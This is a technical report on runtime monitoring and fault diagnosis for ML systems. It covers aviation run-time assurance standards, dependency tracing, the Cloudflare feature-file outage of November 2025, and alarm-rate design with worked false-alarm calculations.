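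Some systems never leave a person enough time to respond. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. One rule triggers if the aircraft is near the right border and pointing further right for more than ten seconds in a row. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres from the runway's edge when the ten seconds begin and drifts towards it at half a metre per second. It will leave the runway after 16 seconds, and braking takes 3 seconds, so a person would have about 3 seconds after the rule triggers to start braking.

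| Invented case | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark X-ray, technician decides | 10 s | 10 min | 11 min | about 21 min | 30 min |
| Drifting aircraft, remote supervisor decides | 10 s | 8 s | 3 s | 21 s | 16 s |
| Drifting aircraft, software decides | 10 s | 1 s | 3 s | 14 s | 16 s |

Here the software has to stop the aircraft first and tell the supervisor afterwards. If the aircraft drifted at one metre per second, it would leave the runway after 8 seconds, before the ten-second rule could trigger. The monitor would then need an earlier sign of trouble, because deciding faster wouldn't help.

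The monitor's own computing time also delays detection. *ReAP* (2026) compares failure monitors for a robot whose learned policy, the model that chooses its movements, takes 67 milliseconds per run. The fastest monitor took about 10 milliseconds and the slowest 776, long enough for the policy to run eleven times. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists out-of-date sensor data as another cause of late detection. Some monitors simulate the outcome of planned actions so that they can warn before a failure begins, but their warnings are only as accurate as the simulation.

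### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Traditional certification relies on evidence from the design stage, which is hard to produce for a learned component. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers makers of uncrewed aircraft a way to limit the component's behaviour in flight, either instead of that evidence or in addition to it. The standards body first published it in 2017, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It requires four trusted parts around the component:

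- An input manager checks that incoming data are valid and consistent with each other.
- A safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state.
- One or more recovery functions serve as the fallback.
- A switch passes on either the component's output or a recovery function's, and never both.

The designer sets two limits. The monitor triggers recovery at the inner limit, because crossing the outer one means that the arrangement has failed. If the outer limit is 30 metres above the ground and the inner one 50 metres, an aircraft that sinks at 5 metres per second has 4 seconds to recover. F3269 therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

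A monitor protects the system only in situations that both it and a recovery function can handle. For example, a monitor that works in fog does not help there if the recovery function needs a clear view.

In one of the standard's examples, the untrusted component is a human pilot. Some US Air Force F-16s carry a system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, steers away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. An alarm alone would not help a disoriented or unconscious pilot.

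The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for extensive evidence about the learned component. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for the training data and the learning process as well as for monitoring. The system should be able to monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence in those outputs, and record the results. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in the most critical parts, which for airborne equipment are those at levels A and B.

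EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent, and where a monitor that only informs may not reach anyone in time. The proposal was still not final in September, when EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific and told them that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerting and a means of override.

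Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, for individual fields of aviation, would follow in 2026.

### From simulated runs to rules in flight

The runway monitor by He and Schumann follows the ASTM pattern and adds a method for finding the rules. It combines SYSAI, a tool that analyses the system before it goes into service, with R2U2, a tool that monitors it in operation.

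1. SYSAI has the aircraft taxi in a flight simulator from many starting positions and under different conditions. Each run takes about three minutes.
2. It fits a statistical model to the results and uses this to choose the next runs, concentrating on the border between safe and unsafe conditions.
3. The engineers approximate the safe region with a simple shape. One such shape might be an ellipse that contains the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline.
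4. They write the limits as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and duration, such as the ten-second rule.
5. On board, R2U2 checks the formulas against signals that it reads once a second, and operates the switch.

The formulas tolerate brief violations to avoid too many false alarms, but this delays detection. R2U2 can also combine formulas with sensor filters and probability calculations. According to the overview *R2U2*, it can run in software or hardware.

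The network had learned only from images taken at 9 am, and the simulations showed that the steering effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway. A designer could easily have overlooked this fault. The engineers added a rule that allows operation only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 pm, so the rule may allow operation for half an hour too long.

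The aircraft has two steering networks. One steers better overall but does badly when dirt covers certain parts of the lens, and the other is less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears on one of those parts, the monitor switches to the less sensitive network. It uses the trusted fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. The paper by He and Schumann doesn't report how many failures the finished monitor catches.

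### Shared blind spots and shared data

A monitor may fail when the model does. The ten-second rule takes the aircraft's position and heading from the network's output. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule won't trigger, even if the aircraft is very close to the edge. He and Schumann add data from a navigation system such as GPS, which helps with some of the other rules, but they don't treat those data as verified.

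The usual reply is to make the monitor as different from the model as possible. ASTM suggests using several monitors with different methods and inputs. A different method alone may not be enough. If the invented hospital bought a second ranking model from another company and fed it the same badly converted images, both models might give low scores, and their agreement would look reassuring. To avoid this, the second model would have to receive the scanner's original files and convert them separately.

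Bansal and colleagues trace how faults travel through a car's data flow to work out which data its safety checker may take from the learned software. If a learned preprocessing step feeds the obstacle detector and both are faulty, a checker that doesn't use that step still catches the error, but one that does lets it through with probability *f*₁ × *f*₃. Here *f*₁ is the chance that a detector error affects the car's planning, and *f*₃ is the chance that the preprocessing fault also spoils the checker. With *f*₁ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.2, the probability is 10% instead of zero. Bansal and colleagues therefore forbid the checker to use anything that feeds the model it monitors.

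They do allow it to use the learned lane detector, because neither that detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. The car can then ignore distant obstacles to the side instead of braking for everything in view. But this definition of independence allows two functions to share a camera, so one bad image could cause errors in both. The guarantee does not cover lane and obstacle detection failing together, and it assumes no sensor fails.

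### When the fallback is unsafe

Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, which is a poor response if a lorry is following close behind. Its guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. The checker developed by Bansal and colleagues first sends the obstacle's position to the planning software for a new plan, and brakes only if that plan is also unsafe. The timing condition has to allow for this extra step.

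F3269 explicitly covers the case where a recovery function takes over but still can't keep the aircraft within its limits. It allows several recovery functions, and the monitor could choose the one with the lowest risk. A recovery function should report when it is unavailable so that the monitor doesn't switch to it.

Reading X-rays in arrival order can also be too slow when many are waiting. If 60 X-rays are waiting and the only radiologist on duty reads one every two minutes, the last patient waits two hours. The hospital would need another fallback for busy nights, such as having the person who takes the X-ray mark obvious emergencies. In cloud computing, blocking an agent's change leaves the old configuration running. This is usually harmless, but not if the change would have fixed a security hole.

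The switch can do damage if it is abrupt or if control jumps back and forth. The design by He and Schumann can phase one component out gradually, and one of the monitor's rules limits how often the monitor may switch.

### When the added parts fail

Suppose a learned controller would cause 100 accidents in 100,000 hours, and a monitor, switch and fallback together prevent 97 of them. Suppose also that the monitor switches needlessly once every 100 hours, and that one needless switch in 1,000 causes an accident. That adds one accident, for a total of four. If the monitor switched needlessly every hour, it would add 100 accidents, for a total of 103, slightly more than with no monitor.

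Defenders of the design reply that the added parts are much simpler than the learned component, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly. ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of these parts and advises them to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

That rate is hard to measure once a monitor can act. If it stops an aircraft and no accident follows, the alarm may have been false, or the stop may have prevented one. *Physical AI* therefore calls for separate evidence of whether a failure was developing. Engineers could, for example, replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the stop.

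Monitors can also fail because their data are stale, their thresholds are wrong or the service that runs them goes down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends deciding in advance what the system does when a monitor fails, and keeping essential protection local so that it still works if central monitoring is lost. At the invented hospital, the 20-minute rule could run on the worklist's server, where it would continue to run if the connection to the model's manufacturer failed.

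## Joining the model's signals to the monitoring of the surrounding system

When the invented hospital's monitor registers a fall in the model's urgency scores for images from one scanner, the model is still working as its developer built it. The fault is in the program that converts the images before they reach the model, and the harm appears afterwards in the worklist. The scanner's manufacturer, the hospital's IT department, the model's developer and the radiologists each look after a different part of this chain, and each can truthfully say that their own part is running.

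### Why a fault appears away from its cause

Most parts of an ML system accept any input in the right format, so a fault passes through the system until it reaches a part that can't process it or affects a measurement that somebody watches. One team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups had noticed a sharp drop in throughput, the number of predictions per unit of time. Throughput alarms are mainly meant to catch trouble with the servers that run the model, but here the cause was a feature (one of the model's input values) that was arriving empty from an upstream system. Another team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" on a rise in false positives before it found a configuration change where the company reads in its source data.

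Faults in the data were the dominant problem in six of the seven sessions. The machine-learning team mainly watched the model's predictions, also in six of the seven. These teams measure near the end of the processing chain, although most faults start near the beginning.

A single symptom can also have many causes. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. A language model may produce gibberish because of a faulty graphics processor, a wrong setting, a programming error or a customer's misuse. Infrastructure was the most common cause of serious incidents but accounted for only 27.2% of them, followed by configuration (24.5%), code (21.5%), customers' usage (14.1%) and operators' mistakes (12.7%).

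People rather than monitors discovered 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the other services. Generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to end on average (1.12 time units against 0.65, in a unit Microsoft does not disclose). Some of the difference is because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and the data stop in early 2024. But generative AI incidents took longer with every kind of repair that the researchers compared, and they attributed part of the extra time to the difficulty of finding the cause.

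### Identifiers, versions and changes

A running system emits telemetry, meaning measurements, logs and records of requests. The simplest way to join it is to give each request a number and have every program write that number into its records. At the hospital, the records of one X-ray might look like this:

| Source | Time | Record for X-ray 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner 3 | 02:14:05 | scanner software 8.2 |
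| Data preparation | 02:14:09 | conversion program 5.0, average brightness 0.21 |
| Model | 02:14:10 | model version 2.3, urgency score 0.04 |
| Worklist | 02:14:11 | position 38 of 41 |
| Radiologist's report | 06:50:00 | collapsed lung |

Read together, these lines show that the model gave a low score to an urgent case and that the image was dark when it arrived, though none of them is an error message. Without the common number, someone would have to match the records by time, which becomes guesswork when several scanners send images in the same second.

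One such case could still be an ordinary mistake by the model, but the hospital can group thousands of X-rays by the recorded versions to help tell the difference. If the average score is 0.30 under scanner software 8.1 and 0.09 under 8.2, with the same model version throughout, a change to the model can't explain the fall. The hospital can check versions of the features and their underlying data in the same way. Teams in the focus groups usually had such records. A participant from a financial technology company said everyone could look up the configuration before and after a change, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden shift in the data.

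Plotting recent changes on the same timeline as the measurements shows which changes might have caused a fault, but on its own it seldom shows which one did. An organisation that makes 48 changes a day will have made two, on average, in the hour before any fault. Staggering updates narrows the list. If the hospital's scanners receive the new software on different nights, and each scanner's scores fall on the night of its own update, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

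The log is least useful for old faults. One team discovered after a few months that a filter in its own code had been discarding a quarter of its data, and by then many other changes had followed the one that caused the fault. A stored daily count of rows would have shown the date of the drop, and the team could then have looked up that day in the log.

Engineers can sometimes end an incident knowing only which change to undo. Programming errors caused 21.5% of the serious incidents at Microsoft, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by correcting code. To restore service, they often went back to an earlier version or improvised a workaround, and left the proper correction for later.

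### Dependency maps

A dependency map records which components supply data to which others. At the hospital, the scanner feeds the conversion program, which feeds the model, which feeds the worklist. If monitors report dark images, low scores and long waits within the same hour, software that has the map can help prevent an alarm flood by sending one message that names the conversion program as the probable cause and lists the low scores and long waits underneath.

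A simple rule is to treat the abnormal component whose inputs look normal as the probable cause. The rule depends on complete measurements. If nobody measures the brightness of the converted images, it will identify the model as the probable cause. Participants in four of the seven focus groups described such gaps, often at the border between two teams. They couldn't find the cause of a problem from a downstream signal alone, or tell whether an upstream signal mattered without a downstream one.

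One team therefore treats a shift as relevant only if several signals move together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of the predictions. The team gets fewer false alarms this way, but it would miss the fault at the hospital, where no values are missing.

The order in which measurements change is another clue to a fault's origin. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models with Residual Connection Structures* (2026) describes an earlier system that finds when each measurement changed and sorts these times to infer how the fault spread. The method can mislead when some measurements respond more slowly than others, because an hourly average may register a fault long after a count that updates every second, even if the fault behind the average came first.

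Newer tools combine these clues. *GALA* (2026) covers applications made of many small programs that call one another. It ranks possible causes from the programs' measurements and adds a score based on the paths of individual requests. Language-model agents then investigate, but only along the connections in the dependency map. Without that restriction, an agent could propose a plausible chain of causes between two programs that never exchange data.

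Such tools grew up around slow responses and failed calls, which a silent failure doesn't produce. For learned components, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a map that traces changes in the data themselves. The idea is that a variable can change for two reasons: either its causes changed, or the way it depends on them did. For the share of urgent scores at the hospital, with *b* for the brightness of an image, this gives:

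P(urgent) = Σ P(urgent | *b*) × P(*b*)

Suppose the model marks 10% of normally bright images as urgent and 1% of dark ones. Before the scanner update, one in 100 of the scanner's images was dark, so the model marked about 10% of them as urgent. Since the update, all of them have been dark, and the model marks 1%. To explain the fall, the software swaps old and new parts. Today's model with the old mix of bright and dark images gives about 10% again, while the old model with today's mix gives 1%, so the change in brightness explains the whole fall. If several parts changed at once, the result depends on the order of the swaps, and the software can average over all orders (the Shapley value from game theory).

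The search then proceeds in three steps:

1. Find the subsystem where the change began, which also identifies the team to call. At the hospital, this is data preparation.
2. Look inside it for a setting, a program version or a failed job that explains the change, such as the new image format.
3. If nothing inside does, look for an outside cause, such as a different group of patients. If that fails too, the cause remains open.

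This matters because the remedies differ. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that a drift test reveals little about why the data changed, and that tracing the source can prevent needless retraining. Retraining the hospital's model on dark images could even do harm, since somebody may repair the conversion a week later and the model would then be fitted to the wrong images. So far, however, Leest and colleagues have only proposed the maps and worked through an example, leaving evaluation to future work. Someone also has to draw each map and keep it current. Only two of the seven focus groups had a team with even an automatically generated diagram of its data processing, though one of those teams used it to find a faulty filter almost at once.

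### OpenTelemetry and its conventions for AI

Programs from different makers can share identifiers only if they write them in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies a common format. It records a request's path through a system as a trace, which consists of spans. Each span covers one operation and contains its start time, end time and properties.

The OpenTelemetry project is drawing up conventions that fix the names of those properties for language models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, measurements, model calls and the steps of an agent. For example, the span for a model call is named after the type of operation and the requested model. With these shared names, an engineer can follow a user's question through a search, two model calls and a tool, even if four companies wrote the software.

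The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are usable but unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still had the status "Development" and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in five successive versions. For example, version 1.37 renamed the property that identifies the model's provider, and 1.38 added an event for evaluations, which could record a judge model's verdict.

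When a property is renamed, a chart that searches for the old name will find nothing and may show an empty line that looks like low activity. The project therefore tells makers of existing software to keep emitting the old version unless a user opts in to the new one. As a result, two programs in the same company may use different names for some time.

These conventions cover generative AI, so the hospital would have to choose its own names for properties such as the scanner's software version and make sure that those properties are recorded.

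### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a learned model to score every request, and website owners can use the scores to block automated traffic. A feature file lists the traits the model uses. Cloudflare updates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bots. On 18 November 2025, a faulty feature file caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

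| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the access permissions of a database |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic (Cloudflare's summary says 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the trouble |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the impact on two internal services |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
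| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

A database query produced the file by asking for the columns of a certain table, without naming the database that the table was in. That had been harmless while the query could see only one database. The new permissions let it see the underlying copies as well, so many features appeared in the list more than once. The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, a limit that seemed generous with about 60 in use. The faulty file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having roughly doubled, which would not by itself take 60 features past 200, and does not explain the difference.)

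The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that forwards requests, a customer was using. The newer version crashed when it read the file, and visitors got an error page. The older version kept forwarding traffic without any errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while websites that didn't use it were unaffected.

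Staff at first suspected a very large attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again, which internal faults rarely cause. This happened because the permission change was reaching the database cluster gradually. The query sometimes ran on an updated machine and sometimes on an old one, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it made some staff think that an attacker was targeting both.

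The most visible early symptom was in Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare services use, and the team spent time rerouting its traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05, as a workaround, the team moved Workers KV and the login service Access to an older version of the proxy, which also had the fault but was less affected by it.

Cloudflare's debugging systems attached extra information to every error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow down the network's responses. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another service that had failed. Cloudflare wrote in a December 2025 follow-up post that security controls also kept some engineers from the tools they needed.

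### Signals that could have shortened the diagnosis

The following analysis is made in hindsight and is not part of Cloudflare's account. Detection took three minutes from the first errors in the timeline. Diagnosis took another two hours and six minutes, until 13:37, and the repair a further 53 minutes. Joining the signals better could have shortened mainly the diagnosis.

Recording the feature file's version with every request would probably have been the most useful addition. Staff could then have compared error rates by version and found almost no errors under the good files and many under the bad ones. The alternation between good and bad files looked like an attack, but it would have let staff repeat this comparison every few minutes. A consistent match between errors and file versions would have been evidence against an attack, because an attacker would have no reason to time traffic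 to the version of an internal file.

Counting the features in each file would have shown a jump at the same moments, and a check before distribution could have stopped the file.

A stream monitor of the model's bot scores would have shown a drop to zero on the older proxy at about the time the newer one began to crash. Because the two programs failed in different ways, the most likely cause was something they shared, and they shared the file. An engineer would have needed both the errors and the scores to draw this inference.

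A dependency map would have shown that Workers KV and Access both relied on the proxy. This would have drawn attention away from Workers KV, but it would not have explained why the proxy was crashing. The change log would have included the permission change, made 23 minutes before the first errors, but that entry would have been hard to single out because nobody knew that the query depended on those permissions, and a company of this size makes many changes in 23 minutes.

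Measurements from outside Cloudflare helped narrow down the cause a little. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, saw Cloudflare's servers return errors, whereas a network fault would have made connections fail. This suggested a problem in how the servers processed requests, but it didn't rule out an attack, because overloaded servers also return errors.

According to an update of May 2026, Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors their effect and automatically reverses them if the measurements get worse. It has also introduced a company-wide change log. If a new configuration file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one, and if there is none, it lets traffic through without the usual protection.

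These measures would very likely have prevented the crash, but they are better suited to failures that raise the error rate than to those that don't. On the older proxy the error rate stayed normal, so a staged release that was checked only for errors would have sent the bad file to everyone. Each team at Cloudflare chooses the measurements used to determine whether a release continues, and for a learned component these need to include its output. Letting traffic through also replaces a visible outage with a period of weaker bot detection, which somebody has to be told about.

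### What 94 sources cover

Few published approaches would join all the signals in the Cloudflare case. The review by Naveed and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the broadest survey. The researchers searched four academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the first 200 results from Google, which produced 7,186 hits. They kept 60 after removing duplicates and screening the rest, then added 34 by following citations in both directions. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools.

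None of the 94 sources covers all five layers of an ML system, and only eight cover four. This is slightly less serious than it sounds, because some systems don't have all five. The hospital's X-ray model, for example, has no agent layer, so four layers would cover it fully. But many sources cover only one or two layers, often the model alone or the model and its input data.

There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live production. The review included only approaches that practitioners had built or used, so lack of opportunity can't fully explain the small number of live tests. However, 42 of the 45 sources without an evaluation are grey literature, which includes vendor websites, where one would not expect to find a careful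 trial. The lack of evaluations gives buyers little basis for judging the products, but it doesn't show that they fail.

The challenge reported most often, in 31 sources, is isolating the root cause of a problem across the parts of a system. Next, 30 report organisational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities and teams that can't see each other's data. Ten sources offer some help with the organisational gaps, and only a few directly support diagnosis across several components.

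The review's two main researchers each extracted the data from half of the sources, without formally measuring their agreement, and they didn't grade the sources by quality. They also excluded methods tested only on benchmarks, so the counts leave out much academic work on root causes.

Naveed and colleagues recommend fault injection for future tests. Engineers deliberately corrupt data or break a component, then measure whether the monitoring identifies the right source and how long that takes. The hospital could do this in a test system by darkening the images from one scanner. If the monitoring attributed the fault to the model instead of the scanner, the hospital would have found the gap before it affected a patient.

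### One platform or several tools

An organisation that wants to monitor a model together with the surrounding system can buy one platform for everything or connect several specialised tools. Many have neither. Leest and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves.

A single platform has the advantage of joining the signals itself. Measurements share a timeline, and an engineer can go from an alarm to the affected requests without changing programs. Of the 60 tools in the review by Naveed and colleagues, five cover four layers: Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic AI Observability and Superwise. A specialised tool can examine its own layer more closely. TensorFlow Data Validation, for instance, checks only the data before they reach the model, but it learns what the data should look like and detects departures. A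 team using five specialised tools, however, has to compare five sets of findings during an incident.

Cost depends mainly on how much an organisation stores. A chatbot that handles a million requests a day, with records of 20 kilobytes each, produces 20 gigabytes daily. Keeping a random 1% cuts this to 0.2 gigabytes but discards 99% of the wrong answers. A common compromise is to keep every slow or failed request and a sample of the others. This works well for ordinary software but badly for silent failures, which are not slow and raise no error, so only a sample of them is kept. It makes more sense to keep a few properties of every request, such as the versions and the score, and the full content of a sample. A hospital with a few hundred X-rays a day can afford to keep everything.

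Privacy weighs against the broad platforms, because all five are commercial hosted services and the records may contain patients' images or users' private questions. Ten sources in the review report privacy and data governance as a challenge, and six address it. The hospital could keep the images on its own computers and send out only a random identifier, the versions, the brightness and the score. This would have been enough to find the conversion fault, but someone inside the hospital would have to look for faults that show only in the image itself.

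Vendor lock-in depends partly on data formats. If the programs emit OpenTelemetry records, an organisation can send those records to a different vendor without rewriting the programs, apart from the properties whose names are still changing. Thresholds, baselines and dashboards are harder to move because they usually exist only in the vendor's own format. Years of stored history may also exist only in that format.

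On balance, common identifiers and recorded versions matter more than whether a team uses one platform or several separate tools. Separate tools can provide most of what a platform does if they write their findings to one store with the same request number. Even a platform can't connect the fall in scores to the scanner's update if it never receives the scanner's software version. A small team without engineers to maintain the connections between tools will still be better off with a platform.

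The hypothetical hospital has fewer options than a company like Cloudflare because it can't install anything on the scanner manufacturer's machines or the model developer's servers. But it can require in its purchase contracts that every supplier record the X-ray's number and the software version, and announce updates before installing them.

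## When a signal should become an alarm

Once the invented hospital has image brightness, urgency scores, waiting times and software versions on one timeline, it could send somebody a message whenever any of them changes. Refineries and chemical plants faced the same situation decades ago, when computerised control systems meant that adding another alarm took almost no effort. The standards they developed define an alarm in a way that excludes most such messages.

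The US standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or visible sign that indicates to the operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* quotes the 2009 edition, which lacked the word "timely". The International Society of Automation (ISA) drew on an older guide, EEMUA 191, to write the standard, and the international standard IEC 62682 builds on ISA-18.2.

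exida's *Alarm Management*, from a safety consultancy, goes through the definition part by part. A stopped pump is not an alarm if pumps stop in normal operation. A limit that only starts an automatic action or writes a log entry is not one either, and nor is a message meant for an engineer or a manager. That last restriction is too narrow for an ML system, because the developer who has to repair the model also needs messages with a deadline. But the main requirement carries over. If nobody can name a response, the signal should not interrupt anyone.

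### Alarm rationalisation

Alarm rationalisation applies this test to every candidate. According to Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a team compares each candidate with the principles in a written alarm philosophy, decides whether it is a legitimate alarm, specifies its design and records the reasoning to guide the operator's response. The most common method, NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) explains, is a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the longest time available to respond. At the hospital, the result might look like this:

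| Signal | Response | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from one scanner collapse | Technician switches that scanner's images to arrival order | 30 minutes | Alarm |
| One image is unusually dark | Software moves it to the top of the worklist | Seconds | Log entry |
| The share of urgent scores creeps up over a month | Developer compares scores with recent reports | A week | Ticket |
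| Processor load rises from 40% to 60% | None | – | Dashboard only |

A ticket is an entry in a work queue that somebody deals with in working hours.

The team then designs the alarms that remain. ISA (2024) lists delay times and deadbands among the settings to choose. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the value stays beyond its limit for a set time. A deadband stops an alarm from repeatedly switching on and off when a value hovers around the limit. For example, an alarm that sounds when average brightness falls below 0.30 might clear only when the average rises above 0.35.

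Alarm limits can also depend on what the equipment is doing. While an engineer services a scanner, it may produce only dark test images, and an alarm with a fixed limit would sound the whole time. NIH describes state-based alarms, which change their limits and priority with the detected operating state.

### Alarm rates and floods

ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* mentions a target of fewer than one to two alarms every ten minutes, or 144 to 288 a day. An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage, and exida gives ten or more in ten minutes as an example. These figures are for an operator whose main job is watching the plant. The hospital's technician has other work, so a sensible limit there would be far lower.

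The standard example of an alarm flood is the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disturbed the plant, and about five hours later hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate in exida's example of a flood.

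Nobody can read messages at that speed, let alone work out which one matters. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists problems other than the alarms: displays that gave no overview of the process, inadequate maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

A plant can be in trouble without an accident to draw attention to it. At the site in ISA's article, nuisance alarms filled three to four pages of the alarm list, and the horn had been off since the plant was commissioned, so new alarms made no sound. ISA advises concentrating on whether each alarm meets the definition of an alarm, after which the quantity "takes care of itself". This is less likely to work for a learned component, because its monitors often raise alarms that would deserve a response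 if they were true, but most of them are false.

### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that takes 2,000 X-rays a day, and the model misranks 10 of them. A monitor flags 90% of the misranked images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Each day it raises 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones (5% of 1,990). Only about 8% of its flags are correct, even though the monitor seems accurate.

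In general, if *b* is the share of images with an error, *s* the share of errors the monitor catches and *f* the share of good images it flags:

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* = 0.005, a better catch rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all ten errors, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

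Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected alerts at a working security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's networks for intruders. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), citing the study in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, report that between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day and that 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

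Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected the activity it was written for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners and concluded that most of what practitioners experience as false positives are benign triggers. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because the activity is already detected correctly.

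Drift alarms often have this weakness too. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* describes an alert triggered by a sudden drop in a website's visits from younger users. The drop could be a harmless blip, a real change in the market or a bug in the company's own data. The hospital could avoid some alarms with harmless causes by giving the monitor the calendar of scanner maintenance and relocations.

### Pooling flags before raising an alarm

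The scanner fault affects every image from one machine, so the hospital group can count flags per scanner instead of treating each flag as a separate alarm. Each scanner takes 25 images a day. On average, a healthy scanner produces 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 flags a day, ignoring the few genuine errors, and a broken one produces 25 × 0.9 = 22.5.

The gap is so wide that almost any threshold within it will work, which makes the imperfect monitor a very reliable alarm for this one kind of fault. If the alarm sounds when a scanner reaches eight flags in a day, a healthy scanner has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting it off on a given day. Across all 80 scanners, that means one false alarm in about 21 months, compared with 100 a day if every flag set off the alarm.

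The calculation assumes that false flags occur independently. A scanner on a children's ward might produce many unusual images every day and reach eight flags regularly, so each scanner needs its own baseline.

Pooling also delays the alarm. Eight flags take about nine images from a broken scanner, which is more than eight hours if the scanner produces 25 images spread evenly over 24 hours. Urgent patients can't wait that long, so the software should still move each flagged image (about 109 of 2,000 a day) up the worklist at once. The pooled alarm is meant to get the scanner problem fixed.

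*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a related method that security teams use, called risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds to a risk score for the entity it concerns, and analysts get an alert only when that score crosses a threshold.

Counting flags by scanner would miss a new model version that overlooks one type of fracture everywhere, because each scanner would contribute only a flag or two. Counting by model version would catch that more easily but could miss a single broken scanner. The hospital group can count both ways, though this requires more tests.

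### False alarms from repeated tests

Every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team tests 50 features (input values) for drift every hour at the customary 5% significance level, so each test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The team runs 50 × 24 = 1,200 tests a day and can expect 60 false alarms, even if nothing changes.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,200 tests a day and a significance level of 0.05, each test uses a threshold of 0.05 / 1,200, or about 0.004%, and the chance of one or more false alarms in a day is at most 5%. But a real change then has to be much larger, or the sample much bigger, for a test to detect it.

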